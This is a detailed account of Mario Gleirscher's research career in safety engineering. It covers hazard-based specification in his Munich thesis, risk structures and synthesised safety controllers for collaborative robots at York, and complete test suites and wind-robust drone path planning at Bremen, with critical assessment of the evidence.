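# Mario Gleirscher: career and research in Munich, York and Bremen

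## Training and doctoral thesis in Munich

Mario Gleirscher is a computer scientist who works on the safety of machines that act on their own, such as factory robots, vehicles and drones. He received his doctorate from the Technische Universität München (TUM) in 2014. He then held research fellowships at the University of York, where he worked on robots that share their workspace with people, and later worked at the University of Bremen. *Mario Gleirscher*, his entry in a bibliographic database, lists at least 58 papers from 2007 to 2025 and all three affiliations as former.

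According to the short biography in his doctoral thesis, *Behavioural Safety of Technical Systems* (2014), Gleirscher trained in mechanical engineering, with production technology as his core area. He also holds a TUM diploma in informatics, with theoretical computer science as the main area and mathematics as the subsidiary subject. By 2014 he had spent three years in commercial software development and eight in research and teaching on systems, requirements and process engineering.

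Manfred Broy, who held the chair of Software & Systems Engineering at TUM, supervised the thesis and was its first examiner. Gleirscher took from Broy's work the practice of describing a system by the behaviour an outsider can observe over time, and of splitting a requirement into what the surroundings must do and what the machine must guarantee if they do. The cash machine in his first case study came from a requirements engineering course that he and Broy taught with colleagues in 2012. The second examiner was Jan Peleska of the University of Bremen, whose group Gleirscher later joined. Gleirscher submitted the thesis on 25 June 2014, and the faculty accepted it on 22 October.

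Besides safety, his papers from those years cover topics such as software reuse in open-source Java projects and fault-finding tools for small software firms. A 2011 paper on choosing test cases by hazard and a 2013 paper on hazard analysis for technical systems lead directly to the thesis.

### Reliable and still unsafe

Four terms recur throughout all his work. A hazard is a state of a machine and its surroundings that can lead to an accident unless something intervenes. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. Formal methods are mathematical ways of describing a system and proving or checking that it behaves as required. A safety controller is the part of a machine's control software that detects hazards and responds, for example by slowing or stopping the machine. The thesis deals mostly with the stage when engineers are still writing the specification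 from which they will build a safety controller.

Gleirscher's running example, a car airbag, shows why reliability is not enough. Even if the sensors never fail and the bag inflates on time in every frontal crash, it can injure someone when a bottle or a child seat is in front of the passenger's panel. No component has broken in that case. The fault lies in the specification, which left out what might be in the way. One remedy Gleirscher names is to instruct drivers to keep such objects out of the release area, which requires no change to the airbag.

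The reverse also holds. An airbag that detects a sensor fault, switches itself off and lights a warning lamp no longer protects the driver in a crash, but it also can't inflate by mistake while the car is moving fast.

Gleirscher writes the goal for the airbag as a formula in a temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time:

P≥0.9999 [ G ( crashed ↔ F<350ms absorbed ) ]

G means "at every moment", F<350ms means "within 350 milliseconds", and the double arrow means "if and only if". So with a probability of at least 99.99%, the airbag catches the driver within 350 milliseconds when there is a crash, and does not inflate when there is none. Specifying only the first half would allow the airbag to inflate during normal driving.

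### Two complaints about practice

Gleirscher first criticises the models used in everyday hazard analysis as imprecise. Engineers commonly rely on fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a failure to the components that could have caused it, and on failure mode and effects analysis, which works forwards from a faulty component to its consequences. Both usually need an existing design. Gleirscher objects that they often leave the link between the safety goals of the whole machine and the requirements on its parts vague, and that their scoring is prone to subjectivity. He also faults two major safety standards, IEC 61508 for control electronics and ISO 26262, which adapts it for cars, for prescribing process and neglecting rigorous models of behaviour.

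His second complaint is that analysts neglect the system's environment, meaning both the people who use the machine and its physical surroundings. He cites figures for German truck accidents in 2003, in which technical causes accounted for 6% and inadequate speed, inattention or fatigue for more than 40%. An analysis that considers only broken parts can do little about that larger share. Gleirscher also cites the "automation paradox", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does by itself, the more the operator's remaining work consists of stepping in when it fails.

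### What "behavioural safety" means

To meet both complaints, Gleirscher models the machine and its environment as two interacting agents. Each of them can behave as specified, behave defectively, or take a protective action. He calls an accident state a mishap. A hazard then becomes a condition on what has happened so far, after which a mishap follows with more than an acceptable probability p. In symbols, with χ for the hazard and φ for the mishap:

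EF ( χ → P>p [ XF φ ] )

The intended reading is that some run of the model reaches a point where χ holds, and that from there the chance of a later φ exceeds p. For a stray airbag release, χ is "no crash in the last 100 milliseconds, and the airbag entered its failing mode in the last 20", φ is a distracted driver in a moving car, and p is 5%. (The formula as printed is weaker than its explanation. An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so any reachable state without χ would satisfy it. The prose, which requires χ to hold, is the version to follow.)

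From each hazard the engineer derives a safety goal. It can demand that the hazard never arises, that the mishap never occurs and the system keeps returning to safety, or that harm, once it occurs, is brief. Behavioural safety is then "the degree of freedom from known hazards", and Gleirscher turns it into a fraction:

behavioural safety = (largest number of safety goals the model meets together) ÷ (number of all safety goals)

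Reaching a score of 1 is a useful rule for when the engineer should stop, but a rather generous measure of safety. The definition covers only what is known, and every goal counts the same whether it concerns a bruise or a death. A specification with a single goal scores 1 as soon as it meets that goal.

### A hand in the cash slot

The method has three stages of two steps each. In the modelling stage, the engineer describes the system and its environment, then the ways either could go wrong. In the analysis stage, the engineer identifies possible mishaps and their causes. In the assurance stage, the engineer writes safety goals and designs measures to meet them, then repeats the process if any goals remain unmet.

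The cash machine case shows the whole process, starting with two ordinary uses, withdrawing and depositing cash. Gleirscher picks out the variables that matter for safety, including the position of the customer's hands and the position of the lid over the cash slot, on a scale from 0 (closed) to 5 (open). The lid has four modes: closed, opening, open and closing. Each action that moves the lid has a precondition, an effect, a probability and a priority.

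Next he adds defects that let the lid start to close when the condition for closing is not met, and reverse or stop partway. He does not need to know which motor or sensor would cause them, because the model covers only what a customer standing at the machine could observe.

To find mishaps, he goes through a list of guide words, which are prompts such as "clamp", "burn" or "electrically shock". From "clamp" he identifies squeezed hands, a mishap in which the lid is not fully open and a hand is in the slot. He then searches backwards through the last 20 time steps of runs that end this way. He finds that the lid has switched from opening straight to closing and that the customer has just put a hand in. He names this combination "unexpected closure" and treats it as the hazard. He rates its severity and probability as low, the customer's exposure as medium and the chance of noticing and controlling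 it as high, which gives a medium safety class.

The resulting goal is that, with a probability of at least 99%, no hand gets squeezed and the machine always returns to a state without the hazard. Gleirscher first divides responsibility for this between the customers and the machine. He assumes that customers keep their hands in the slot for less than five seconds. In return, the machine must keep the lid open when it detects an obstacle, and must press with less than 70 newtons if it closes on a resting hand. He admits that the assumption is weak because customers can easily break it, so he also writes a more tolerant goal that allows a short squeeze. This version relies only on the machine, not on customers, to keep the squeeze short.

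The measure is small. A new closing action is available only when no hand is in the slot, and a new reversing action takes over when a hand is there or when the pressure on the lid reaches its limit. He gives ordinary actions a priority of 3, defective ones 1 and the new protective ones 0.9, with lower numbers taking precedence. The protective action therefore always overrides the defective one, but only because he assumes this ranking in the model. Engineers would have to design and test a real lid mechanism to ensure that it behaves this way.

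His second case, a commercial truck, draws on projects with BMW and ITK Engineering. A fully loaded truck stands on a steep hill with its parking brake on and nobody in the cab. If the brake fails, the truck rolls. Unlike in the first case, Gleirscher places the whole duty on the vehicle, which must detect the defective brake and apply a safe alternative. He assumes nothing about the driver, although he could have required the driver not to leave a loaded truck for longer than a certain time. He puts this hazard in the highest of his safety classes, which is hard to fault, since an absent driver cannot correct anything.

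### How far the evidence goes

Gleirscher evaluates the method through a two-part case study, a literature review and interviews with practitioners. These support different claims, and none shows that the method makes real products safer.

The case study shows that the method's inventor, at least, can carry it through from start to finish. It does not prove that the improved lid meets its goal. Model checking, which automatically and exhaustively checks whether a model satisfies a stated property, would be the natural way to confirm this, but Gleirscher puts the tool support for it out of scope. He also collected no quantitative data, so the 1%, 5% and 99% thresholds are illustrations, and he did not run a controlled experiment comparing engineers who use the method with those who do not.

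In his literature review, Gleirscher sorts earlier approaches by the kind of model they use and the direction in which they reason about causes. He finds that few of them combine several engineering disciplines, models of both system and environment, practical guidance and logical rigour. One group contains approaches that model only observable behaviour and allow for causes that interact. Besides his own work, he places only a 2011 paper on controller synthesis in this group. He also compares his steps with those of two other procedures, one of them from Nancy Leveson, the MIT safety researcher whose view of safety he mostly follows. The comparison is informative, though he drew up the categories himself.

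The interviews are the most interesting of the three, partly because not all of them support his views. Between June and August 2012 he questioned nine safety practitioners, three each at junior, senior and expert level, mostly from the car and truck industries, to test four hypotheses about their work. He found support for his complaint about the neglect of people. One senior engineer objected that ISO 26262 leaves out operating errors by drivers, and Gleirscher concluded that industry was shifting responsibility onto the human operator. The answers on the need for better models were mixed. Several practitioners confirmed that nobody in their field built hazard models systematically or reused them, but three said that customised spreadsheets and tools mostly served their needs, and one expert held that a model of the complete vehicle was neither required nor possible. Gleirscher summed up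 the lack of methods and tools as "an uncritical problem". The interviews therefore support his complaint about the neglect of people more strongly than his complaint about models. He held them before he finished his method, so they can show a need for it but not that it works.

In Chapter 7, Gleirscher acknowledges the method's limits. It uses fewer viewpoints than some competing methods, which saves effort but raises the risk of an oversight. It divides time into equal steps, so fast electronics and slow human reactions are awkward to combine in one model. It also ignores the machine's internal workings, so it would not reveal two faults that cancel each other out.

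The most serious limit is that the model itself may be wrong in a way nobody has noticed, so a machine can match it perfectly and still be dangerous. A machine may also differ harmlessly from a faulty model, and the engineer may mistake the difference for a defect. Gleirscher suggests better training, more guide words and closer measurement of the real machine, but he offers no way to rule out either error. He also leaves open whether the effort of deriving a safe specification exceeds the benefit.

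### From the design office to the road

A specification written with this method is finished before the machine runs. That may be enough for a cash machine, which people can touch in only a limited number of places, but it is harder for a self-driving car, which can meet an open-ended range of situations. In 2017 Gleirscher published several papers on this problem, including one on how to define risk states for autonomous road vehicles and one on how to use hazard analysis in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to operate.

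*From Hazard Analysis to Hazard Mitigation Planning* (2018), which first appeared at the 2017 NASA Formal Methods symposium, is the clearest step beyond the thesis. Its core is an algorithm that maps dangerous states and the ways out of them, starting from the vehicle's initial states in a given driving situation. While any non-accident state has hazards that the map does not yet cover, the algorithm adds how they could endanger the vehicle. It then adds possible mitigations, each with a probability of success and a cost. One hazard can have several stages of mitigation.

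On the road, the vehicle senses hazards that engineers already know, such as a near-collision or a component fault, while engineers add new ones later through offline analysis. A planner would then continuously search the map for the lowest-risk paths, keep a list of those currently available, and coordinate the lower-level controllers that steer and brake. The vehicle therefore chooses its response to a hazard while driving, from options an engineer has prepared, whereas in the thesis the engineer made that choice once, on paper.

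The arrangement keeps the main weakness of the thesis, since the car can only plan its way out of hazards that someone has mapped. But an omission matters for less time, because engineers can add what they missed. The planner was a proposal, described in the conditional. In September 2017 Gleirscher followed it with *Run-Time Risk Mitigation in Automated Vehicles*, a paper for the first workshop on the formal verification of autonomous vehicles. At York he developed the map into what he calls risk structures.

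## York: safety controllers for robots that work beside people

The planner that Gleirscher proposed for cars in 2017 needed a map of hazards that a machine could consult while running. He developed the theory behind such maps at the University of York, first on a German Research Foundation (DFG) fellowship from 2017 to 2019 (project 381212925). According to the DFG's *Prüfbare Erreichung von prüfbar sichersten Zuständen autonomer Maschinen in seltenen Szenarien* (roughly, "verifiably reaching the verifiably safest states of autonomous machines in rare scenarios"), the project aimed to create a formal framework for modelling hazards in particular situations and for designing and verifying the actions that mitigate them. Gleirscher reported a new theory of risk structures, an improved version of his research tool YAP, and studies of argument patterns and of the obstacles to using formal methods.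 He acknowledged that YAP still depended on manual modelling and expert guidance.

The second stage was part of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, a partnership between the Lloyd's Register Foundation and the university. The programme's CSI: Cobot grant supported research on collaborative robots, or cobots, industrial robots that share their workspace with a person.

Gleirscher worked on the theory of risk structures with Radu Calinescu and Jim Woodcock, and on the cobots with Calinescu. In 2019 he wrote a paper with Simon Foster and Yakoub Nemouchi on assurance cases (safety cases in a broader sense) for autonomous robots. In 2020 Foster, Gleirscher and Calinescu worked on the control software of autonomous marine vehicles and showed how to verify models of risk in Isabelle/UTP, a tool for computer-checked proofs. Gleirscher also wrote a survey of formal methods with Foster and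 Woodcock.

### Risk factors and risk structures

A risk factor is a small state model of one hazard or accident, with the phases inactive, active and mitigated. *RiskStructures* (Gleirscher, Calinescu and Woodcock, 2021) gives the example of a car whose brakes fail. The failure makes the factor active. Once the car has halted, for instance at a repair shop, the factor is mitigated, and only a repair makes it inactive again. A near-collision needs no mitigated phase, because braking or swerving can end it directly.

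A risk structure combines several factors and constrains how they depend on each other. One of the paper's examples has four factors: an airbag that goes off without a crash, loss of control, near-collision and collision. With three phases each, they allow 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Most of these make no sense, so the engineer adds constraints. A collision requires an earlier near-collision, a stray airbag release causes a loss of control, and a driver who has lost control can no longer brake or swerve out of a near-collision. Five relevant states remain, and only one has a mitigation. A larger example has six factors with four phases each, the fourth being an accident that has already happened. Constraints reduce its 4,096 combinations to 24.

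The reduction is only as sound as the engineer's beliefs about causes. In *Risk Structures*, a talk given in Shonan, Japan, Gleirscher (2019) called this "the causality problem". He quoted the philosopher David Lewis, who held that "if A had happened, C would have" is true when C holds in the closest possible worlds where A happens. Gleirscher asked which worlds those are.

The 2021 paper treats risk structures as an algebra so that two engineers who analyse the same machine separately can merge their results. A merge pairs only states that agree on the factors both engineers covered. Gleirscher and colleagues prove that the order of merging two structures does not matter, and that merging a structure with itself changes nothing, provided that each event leads to only one next phase. Three structures can also be merged in any grouping if they share no factors or cover exactly the same ones.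 This last result does not cover partial overlap, which is probably usual when several teams study parts of one machine.

They prove similar rules for constraints. An engineer can apply them in any order, and applying one twice has no further effect. Adding a constraint can remove sequences of events from the model but never introduce new ones. This keeps models manageable, but a mistaken constraint can leave out a danger that exists in the real machine. The paper leaves open when constraining the parts before merging them gives the same result as constraining them afterwards.

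The theory also lets a machine rank its states by how bad the consequences could be, but the ranking is coarse. In the driving example, a near-collision on its own ranks equal to a near-collision in a car whose airbag has misfired and whose driver has lost control. Gleirscher and colleagues say the ranking needs refinement. They also discuss its ethics. A machine that always heads for the least harmful state follows a form of negative utilitarianism, the view that one should minimise harm. If all groups of people count equally, they write, one could conclude that a machine should choose at random in trolley problems, where every available action has an unacceptable outcome. They prefer machines that rarely get into such situations.

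### The cobot cell

The main application is a production cell at a British company. The University of Sheffield has a replica of the cell. A robot arm takes a workpiece from a workbench, carries it to a spot welder and brings it back, while an operator exchanges parts at the same bench. A light barrier detects anyone reaching across the bench, and a laser range finder measures how close a person is to the welder.

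The simplest safe response to either sensor is to switch everything off. But frequent stops cost production, and a technical specification for cobots, ISO/TS 15066 of 2016, recommends four gentler safety modes:

- In a **safety-rated monitored stop**, the robot keeps its power but does not work in the shared space at the same time as the person.
- In **hand-guided operation**, the motors only cancel out the arm's weight, and the operator moves it by hand.
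- Under **speed and separation monitoring**, the robot continuously adapts its speed to its distance from the person.
- Under **power and force limiting**, the robot may touch the person, but only with limited force, and the acceptable force depends on the part of the body.

ISO revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025, so anyone applying the method now would have to check these definitions against the new version.

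Designers must decide which mode the safety controller should choose, when, and how it should return to normal work. In *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (2020), Gleirscher and Calinescu approached this problem through controller synthesis, which means computing a controller automatically from a model and a list of requirements instead of programming it by hand. In *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), they and co-authors from York and Sheffield extended the method to running code.

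### Following one hazard

The risk table sets two requirements for the hazard of an operator standing close to the welding spot while the robot is working and the welder is on. The controller must switch off the welder and put the robot into a safety-rated monitored stop. After the operator has left, both machines must resume through a reset procedure.

The engineer then rewrites the row as a risk factor in YAP's input language. The YAP model distinguishes the true condition, a person at the welding spot, from the sensor's reading, a range finder output of "close", because the sensor can be wrong. The 2021 model expands the table's single response to three: a full stop, a monitored stop, or a switch to hand-guided welding. It also has two ways to resume, fetching a new workpiece or finishing the old weld. The engineer scores the options by hand for disruption, nuisance and effort. The full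 stop gets 9 for disruption and the monitored stop 7.5.

YAP translates all this into commands for PRISM, a tool for checking models that involve probabilities. Together with descriptions of the operator, the robot and the welder, the commands form a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each available action leads to the next state with given probabilities. The probabilities for this hazard are guesses. The operator enters the cell while knowing that the machines are active with a probability of 10%, and the range finder misses an entry with a probability of 5%. If the controller fails to detect the hazard or reacts too late, the next risky action has this form:

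hazard present → 0.2 : accident + 0.8 : no accident

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state of the MDP, so each policy contains one candidate safety controller. In 2020 PRISM selected from these policies. In 2021 a second tool, EvoChecker, searched for controllers that no other candidate it found could beat on productivity, nuisance and risk at once. Some had very low risk and low productivity and others the reverse, so the engineer still had to choose among them.

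Model checking, the step that Gleirscher had left out of his thesis, comes next. Some checks only establish that the model makes sense: the hazard can occur but is not inevitable, and the cell can finish a production cycle without getting stuck. Others concern safety. For the operator at the welding spot, two of them are:

G ( active → P>p [ F mitigated ] )

G ( mitigated → P>p [ F inactive ] )

Here F means "eventually". Whenever the hazard is active, the controller must mitigate it with probability above p, and from there the cell must return to normal with probability above p. Without the second property, a controller that stopped the cell forever would pass.

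Finally, the tools translate the chosen controller into C# code. The program waits until a monitored value changes. It then checks whether the change matters and, if so, issues commands, for example to switch to another safety mode and turn on a warning light that signals the operator to leave. The code runs in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the cell in which the robot, welder, sensors and operator each have a software counterpart.

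### What the first evaluation found

Both papers measure safety by asking what happens once a hazard is present:

P [ no accident W safe ]

W means that the first condition holds at least until the second becomes true. The formula therefore gives the probability that the cell gets from a hazardous state to a safe one without an accident. The papers report the lowest, average and highest values across the hazardous states. The average counts every hazardous state equally, however rarely the cell enters it, so it is not the probability of a shift without an accident.

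Gleirscher and Calinescu built seven models, adding one hazard or accident at a time. The first contained only the operator at the welding spot and had 322 states. The seventh had 21,670 states, and PRISM still needed less than a minute for each query. Viewed as a risk structure, the seventh model had only 122 risk states, which an engineer can more plausibly review.

The safety results depended heavily on what PRISM was optimising. When it optimised the controller's use for nuisance and effort, six of the seven models reached 100% freedom from accidents in every hazardous state. When it maximised productivity, four of the seven had a hazardous state from which an accident was certain.

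The 100% figures are limited evidence of a good controller, because the policy also made decisions for the operator and the machines. A policy could therefore score well partly because the simulated operator behaved in helpful ways. Gleirscher and Calinescu acknowledged that their setting limited how far one could infer a good controller from a safe policy. They also had no executable controller yet.

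### What the second evaluation added

The 2021 version addressed both problems by giving the controller a turn after each physical action in the cell and making the operator's remaining choices random, so the optimiser can no longer pick the convenient ones. Gleirscher and colleagues compared the cell with and without a controller for three hazards: a person near the welder, a person anywhere in the safeguarded area, and a person and the robot using the workbench together.

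Average freedom from accidents rose from 87% to 97%, so the average accident probability fell by 77%, from 13% to 3%. The lowest value stayed at 63%, which means that in at least one hazardous state the chance of an accident was 37% with or without the controller. This may well be a state in which the sensor has already missed the operator, since the controller cannot respond to someone it has not detected.

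They also tested whether graded responses are worth the trouble, using the older MDP set-up. The scores below are in the model's own units.

| Response when person and robot share the workbench | Response when a person enters the safeguarded area | Productivity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | Full stop | 37.06 | 0 |
| Power and force limiting | Full stop | 44.75 | 9 |
| Power and force limiting | Speed and separation monitoring | 51.42 | 68 |
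| No controller | No controller | 64.19 | 291 |

The most productive controller was 39% more productive than one that always stops, but still about 20% less productive than the cell without a controller. (The paper's figure is 25% because it measures the gap relative to the controller's productivity.) The controller in the second row seems the better choice. It is about 21% more productive than constant stopping, at very little risk, while the one in the third row is 15% more productive than that but has more than seven times the risk. The choice of response to the operator at the welding spot made no difference to either score, so this comparison cannot show whether offering three responses to that hazard was useful.

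In the digital twin tests, a simulated operator reached across the workbench and then walked to the welder. The researchers ran this scenario 100 times with random waiting times at four points along the way. The controller detected and mitigated the hazards in every run, and the cell resumed work afterwards. The slowest control cycle took about 40 milliseconds. These runs are good evidence that the translation into code worked for this scenario, though they varied only the timing of the same walk.

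In a deliberate misuse test, however, one operator reached across the workbench while a second walked to the welder. The controller responded to the first but missed the second, who stood beside an active welder with no warning to leave. This happened because the risk structure assumed a single operator, who cannot be in both places. To keep the model small, the engineers had used that assumption to rule out people being at the workbench and the welder at the same time. Gleirscher and colleagues replied that a fuller risk assessment would normally catch the case and that it was not relevant to this particular process. That may be true of the company's cell, but the controller had no way to detect that the assumption had failed.

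### How far the guarantee reaches

Model checking proves that the controller meets its requirements in the model, whose numbers are estimates. If an operator walks to the welding spot and faces one risky action there, the assumed rates give a 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% chance that the sensor misses the operator and an accident follows. If the real range finder failed 15% of the time, the chance would be 3%, though the proof about the original model would still be correct.

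Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that they had to guess the rates, because accident data for this kind of cell were generally unavailable and they could not collect their own from the replica. They argue that the method relies more on comparisons than on exact values, because an engineer can judge that one mode is more dangerous than another without knowing by how much, and can run the synthesis again when better data become available. This is a reasonable defence of the choice between controllers, but it does little to support the 97% and 77% figures, which depend directly on the guessed rates.

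Their model also assumes that operators are trained and make realistic mistakes but do not act maliciously. Some earlier methods for robot controllers treat the surroundings as an opponent in a game and look for a strategy that works against the opponent's worst moves. Gleirscher and colleagues planned to move towards stochastic games, in which the surroundings are still a player but chance also affects what happens, so that the guarantee would rest on weaker assumptions.

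The researchers validated the controller in the digital twin instead of the physical cell because Covid-19 restrictions closed the Sheffield laboratory during a critical phase of the project. They argue that the simulation reproduces the cell closely and that the same code could run unchanged on the real machines. However, the simulated sensors report a person's position as one of a few zones, and a real laser scanner in a workshop may give less clear-cut readings. *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the 2021 preprint, also uses the digital twin in place of the physical cell.

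By the time of the preprint, Gleirscher had moved to the University of Bremen. In his project summary for the DFG, he had already described a next step there, working with a local software company to derive test models for safety monitors from risk structures.

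## Bremen: testing safety controllers and planning drone flights

Gleirscher was at the University of Bremen by June 2021, when the preprint on the cobot cell listed it alongside York and Sheffield. He joined the *AG Betriebssysteme, Verteilte Systeme* (operating systems and distributed systems), the group of Jan Peleska, who had been the second examiner of his thesis. Despite its name, the group concentrates on verifying safety-critical control systems and automating their tests, mainly for railways, aircraft and cars. Its web page lists him among the staff with the title Dr. He also supervised students, one of whom became his co-author on the drone work described below.

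The group has close links with industry. Slides by Huang and Peleska describe Verified Systems International, a 1998 university spin-off that builds test tools and test benches for customers such as Airbus and Siemens. It may be the unnamed local company in Gleirscher's DFG summary. In his first papers with Peleska, Gleirscher took up the summary's plan to derive tests from risk structures.

### Why a proved model still needs tested code

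At York, model checking had established what the controller does in the model. But the machine runs a program that a code generator produces from that model. If the generator swaps two branches or drops a condition, the machine may be dangerous even though the proof about the model is correct. Proving the generator correct would rule out such errors, but Gleirscher and Peleska (2021), in *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems*, judged this hard, if not infeasible. Even with such a proof, safety standards would require tests before a machine enters service.

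Their solution starts by having YAP produce two things from the chosen controller. One is the program, in C++. The other is a test reference, a small state machine that pairs each event the controller can observe with the commands it should issue. A software library then computes a complete test suite from the reference: a finite set of tests that every correct implementation passes and every faulty one fails, within a stated class of possible faults. Slides from the University of Bremen give the definition in symbols, here slightly simplified:

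for every M′ in D: M′ conforms to M ⇔ M′ passes TS

M is the reference, TS the test suite and D the set of programs that the tester considers possible. Read from left to right, the formula means that no correct program fails the tests, and from right to left, that no faulty program passes them. D has to be limited because a program could behave correctly for a million inputs and go wrong on the next.

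### A controller with two states

A toy controller for a welder illustrates how a few tests can establish how a program behaves for input sequences of any length. At each step, the controller receives the input "near" if a person is near the welder and "clear" otherwise.

| State | Response to "near" | Response to "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Stop the welder, go to Stopped | Do nothing, stay in Working |
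| Stopped | Do nothing, stay in Stopped | Restart the welder, go to Working |

Three tests are enough if the program under test has at most two states and always reacts the same way to the same input in the same state, and if the tester restarts it before each test.

| Inputs | Expected responses |
|---|---|
| near, near, near | stop, nothing, nothing |
| clear, near | nothing, stop |
| near, clear, near | stop, restart, stop |

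The program starts in one of its two states, here called A. In the first test, the first "near" produces a stop and the second produces nothing, so the first must have moved the program to its other state, B. The third response is again "nothing", so "near" leaves the program in B. In the second test, "clear" produces nothing in A and the next "near" produces a stop, so "clear" leaves the program in A. The third test shows in the same way that "clear" in B restarts the welder and returns the program to A. These results determine all four entries in the controller's table.

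The program could also have a hidden third state, C, which it enters from A on "clear". In C, "near" still produces a stop, but another "clear" silently moves the program to B. This program passes all three tests. After two "clear" readings, however, it behaves as if it had already stopped the welder, so it does not stop it when the next person walks up. A test suite that allows for one extra state catches the fault with the sequence clear, clear, near, but it needs six tests instead of three.

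The test suites in this example follow the W-method, which Tsun Chow published in 1978. Gleirscher and Peleska use the later H-method because it produces far fewer tests.

The crucial assumption is therefore that the program has no more states than the tester has allowed for. Engineers can check this in generated code because YAP writes the program as a flat list of conditions and responses, so simple text-search tools can confirm that it uses the same states as the reference. They must also confirm that it uses the same conditions, because a real sensor can deliver many values that count as "near" and the suite tries only one of them. That is enough only if the program treats them all alike. A hand-written controller with nested branches would be much harder to check.

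### Errors in the test tools

A faulty test tool could fail to detect a faulty controller. The 2021 paper proposed mutation testing as one safeguard, in which a tool plants small errors in the program and the engineers check that the test suite catches every error that changes the program's behaviour. In *Sound Development of Safety Supervisors*, Gleirscher, Plecher and Peleska (2022) gave a fuller argument. They divided the work into five stages: synthesising the controller, generating the reference, generating the code, generating the tests and running them. For each stage they stated what must be true beforehand and what is true afterwards, and argued that every stage delivers what the later ones need.

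They use a separate, much simpler program to check each suite the test generator produces, rather than verifying the generator itself. Another program compares the log of the test run with the suite to make sure that no test was skipped or altered. To ensure the quality of these checking programs, they follow DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, and its supplement on tools, which they consider the strictest available.

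The argument is weakest at its first stage, which assumes that the requirements are complete and the model of the cell is trustworthy. Gleirscher and colleagues also leave the qualification of the model checker out of scope. A complete test suite would not have exposed the failure in the York misuse test, where the controller missed a second operator, because the error was in the model from which the reference is derived. The tests cover only the software module, and the robot, welder and controller had yet to be tested together.

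Neither paper reports how many tests the cobot controller needed. Its three risk factors allow at most 3³ = 27 risk states, so the number of tests was plausibly manageable, but neither paper shows how the effort grows with more hazards. Peleska's group had already developed a method that requires less testing effort for large systems. The method, presented in *Safety-Complete Test Suites*, is guaranteed to find every safety violation but may miss errors that don't affect safety.

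Gleirscher also worked on railways, one of the group's main fields. In 2023 he, Anne Haxthausen and Peleska published a risk assessment of an obstacle detector for slow, driverless freight trains. Their design has three independent modules, each with two detection channels, and a voter that combines the results. They estimated the misclassification risk of the image-recognition software statistically and used probabilistic model checking to calculate the hazard rate of the whole detector. They concluded that the rate could be acceptable in specific settings. That conclusion depends heavily on the modules failing independently, which is hard to ensure when fog or darkness affects several sensors at once.

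### A game against the wind

Engineers can compute a cobot's safety controller once, before the cell goes into operation. A delivery drone, however, flies different routes past different obstacles, so *A Parametric Model for Near-Optimal Online Synthesis with Robust Reach-Avoid Guarantees* (Gleirscher and Hönnecke, 2025) describes how to compute a new controller during the flight for each leg of the route. Philip Hönnecke had built a preliminary version of the method for his 2024 master's thesis, which Gleirscher supervised.

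They treat each leg as a game between the controller and the wind. The drone is a point with a position and a velocity on a grid. At every step the controller can accelerate it in one of 26 directions or not at all, and the wind can push it in one of four horizontal directions or not at all. The controller wins if the drone reaches the next leg within N steps without hitting a fixed obstacle. Because the wind is treated as an opponent, the result holds for any sequence of gusts up to the assumed strength. They therefore don't have to guess how likely each gust is, as the York team had to do for sensor failures.

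The algorithm works backwards from the goal. At the last step, a state has cost 0 if the drone is safely in the goal region and otherwise a prohibitively high cost, written ⊤. For each earlier step k, the algorithm computes

V(x, k) = min over u, max over d, of [ L(x, u, d, k) + V(x′, k+1) ]

Here x is the drone's state, u is the controller's acceleration, d is the push of the wind, and x′ is the state that results from both. L is the cost of the step, which is ⊤ if the drone hits something. The algorithm assumes the worst gust for each acceleration, then picks the acceleration with the lowest worst-case cost.

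Suppose the drone can fly through a gap between two buildings at a cost of 4 in still air, or around them at a cost of 7. A side gust in the gap would blow it into a wall, so the worst-case cost of that route is ⊤. The worst gust on the detour would raise its cost to 9, so the controller takes the detour.

The states with a cost below ⊤ form the winning region, from which the drone can reach the goal whatever the wind does. If the drone's current position is not well inside this region, the algorithm enlarges the search area and tries again. Because time advances in steps, a fast drone could be in front of a thin wall at one step and behind it at the next, so the algorithm rules out moves that cross an obstacle. To save time, it can stop once the number of winning states no longer changes between steps. The route is then safe within the model, but its cost is only close to the minimum.

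### Four simulated deliveries

Gleirscher and Hönnecke tried the method in four simulated settings: a small yard, an industrial area of 200 by 250 metres, a neighbourhood of 400 by 450 metres with several streets, and a random cloud of obstacles.

| Setting | Most states in one search | Longest single computation | Run time for the whole route | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yard | 105 million | 25 min 38 s | 1 h 39 min | 20.1 GiB |
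| Industrial area | 108 million | 47 min 58 s | 1 h 51 min | 37.4 GiB |
| Random obstacles | 65 million | 6 min 54 s | 1 h 3 min | 5.8 GiB |
| Streets | 172 million | 51 min 11 s | 6 h 43 min | 36.2 GiB |

They say the method can handle up to 200 million states, but not in real time. At the model's top speed of 10 metres per second, a drone would fly the length of the neighbourhood in 45 seconds, while the longest computation there took 51 minutes. They expect that a coarser grid and parallel computing could make the average computation at least a hundred times faster, with some loss of precision. If the longest computation sped up by the same factor, it would take about 31 seconds. A drone could then wait in the air for its next controller, but it could not use the method to dodge a bird. Without the speed-up, an operator would have to compute several legs in advance.

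In the design, a higher-level safety controller interrupts the flight to evade a moving obstacle and then hands back control. The simulations do not test this, because they assume that nothing else moves. Since the published figures also measure computing effort rather than how often flights succeed, the case for safety rests mainly on a proof.

### When the search must succeed

That proof is in a companion paper. Gleirscher (2025), in *Solvability of Approximate Reach-Avoid Games*, sets three conditions under which the algorithm is certain to find a suitable controller:

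- A tube of radius δ around some continuous path along the route is free of fixed obstacles. The margin δ must exceed the distance the drone moves in one step at its lowest non-zero speed if the controller has not yet reacted to the wind.
- For every gust within the assumed limit, the controller has an acceleration that at least cancels it.
- Delays in sensing and reacting stay within a bound that depends on the narrowest gap. If δ is 2 metres and the gap is 6 metres wide, the bound is three steps.

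No single condition is enough, since a wall can still block a drone that can resist every gust. If all three conditions hold and the drone starts in a safe place, the controller gets it to the next leg within N steps, without collisions and despite the assumed wind. A second theorem extends this guarantee to the whole route.

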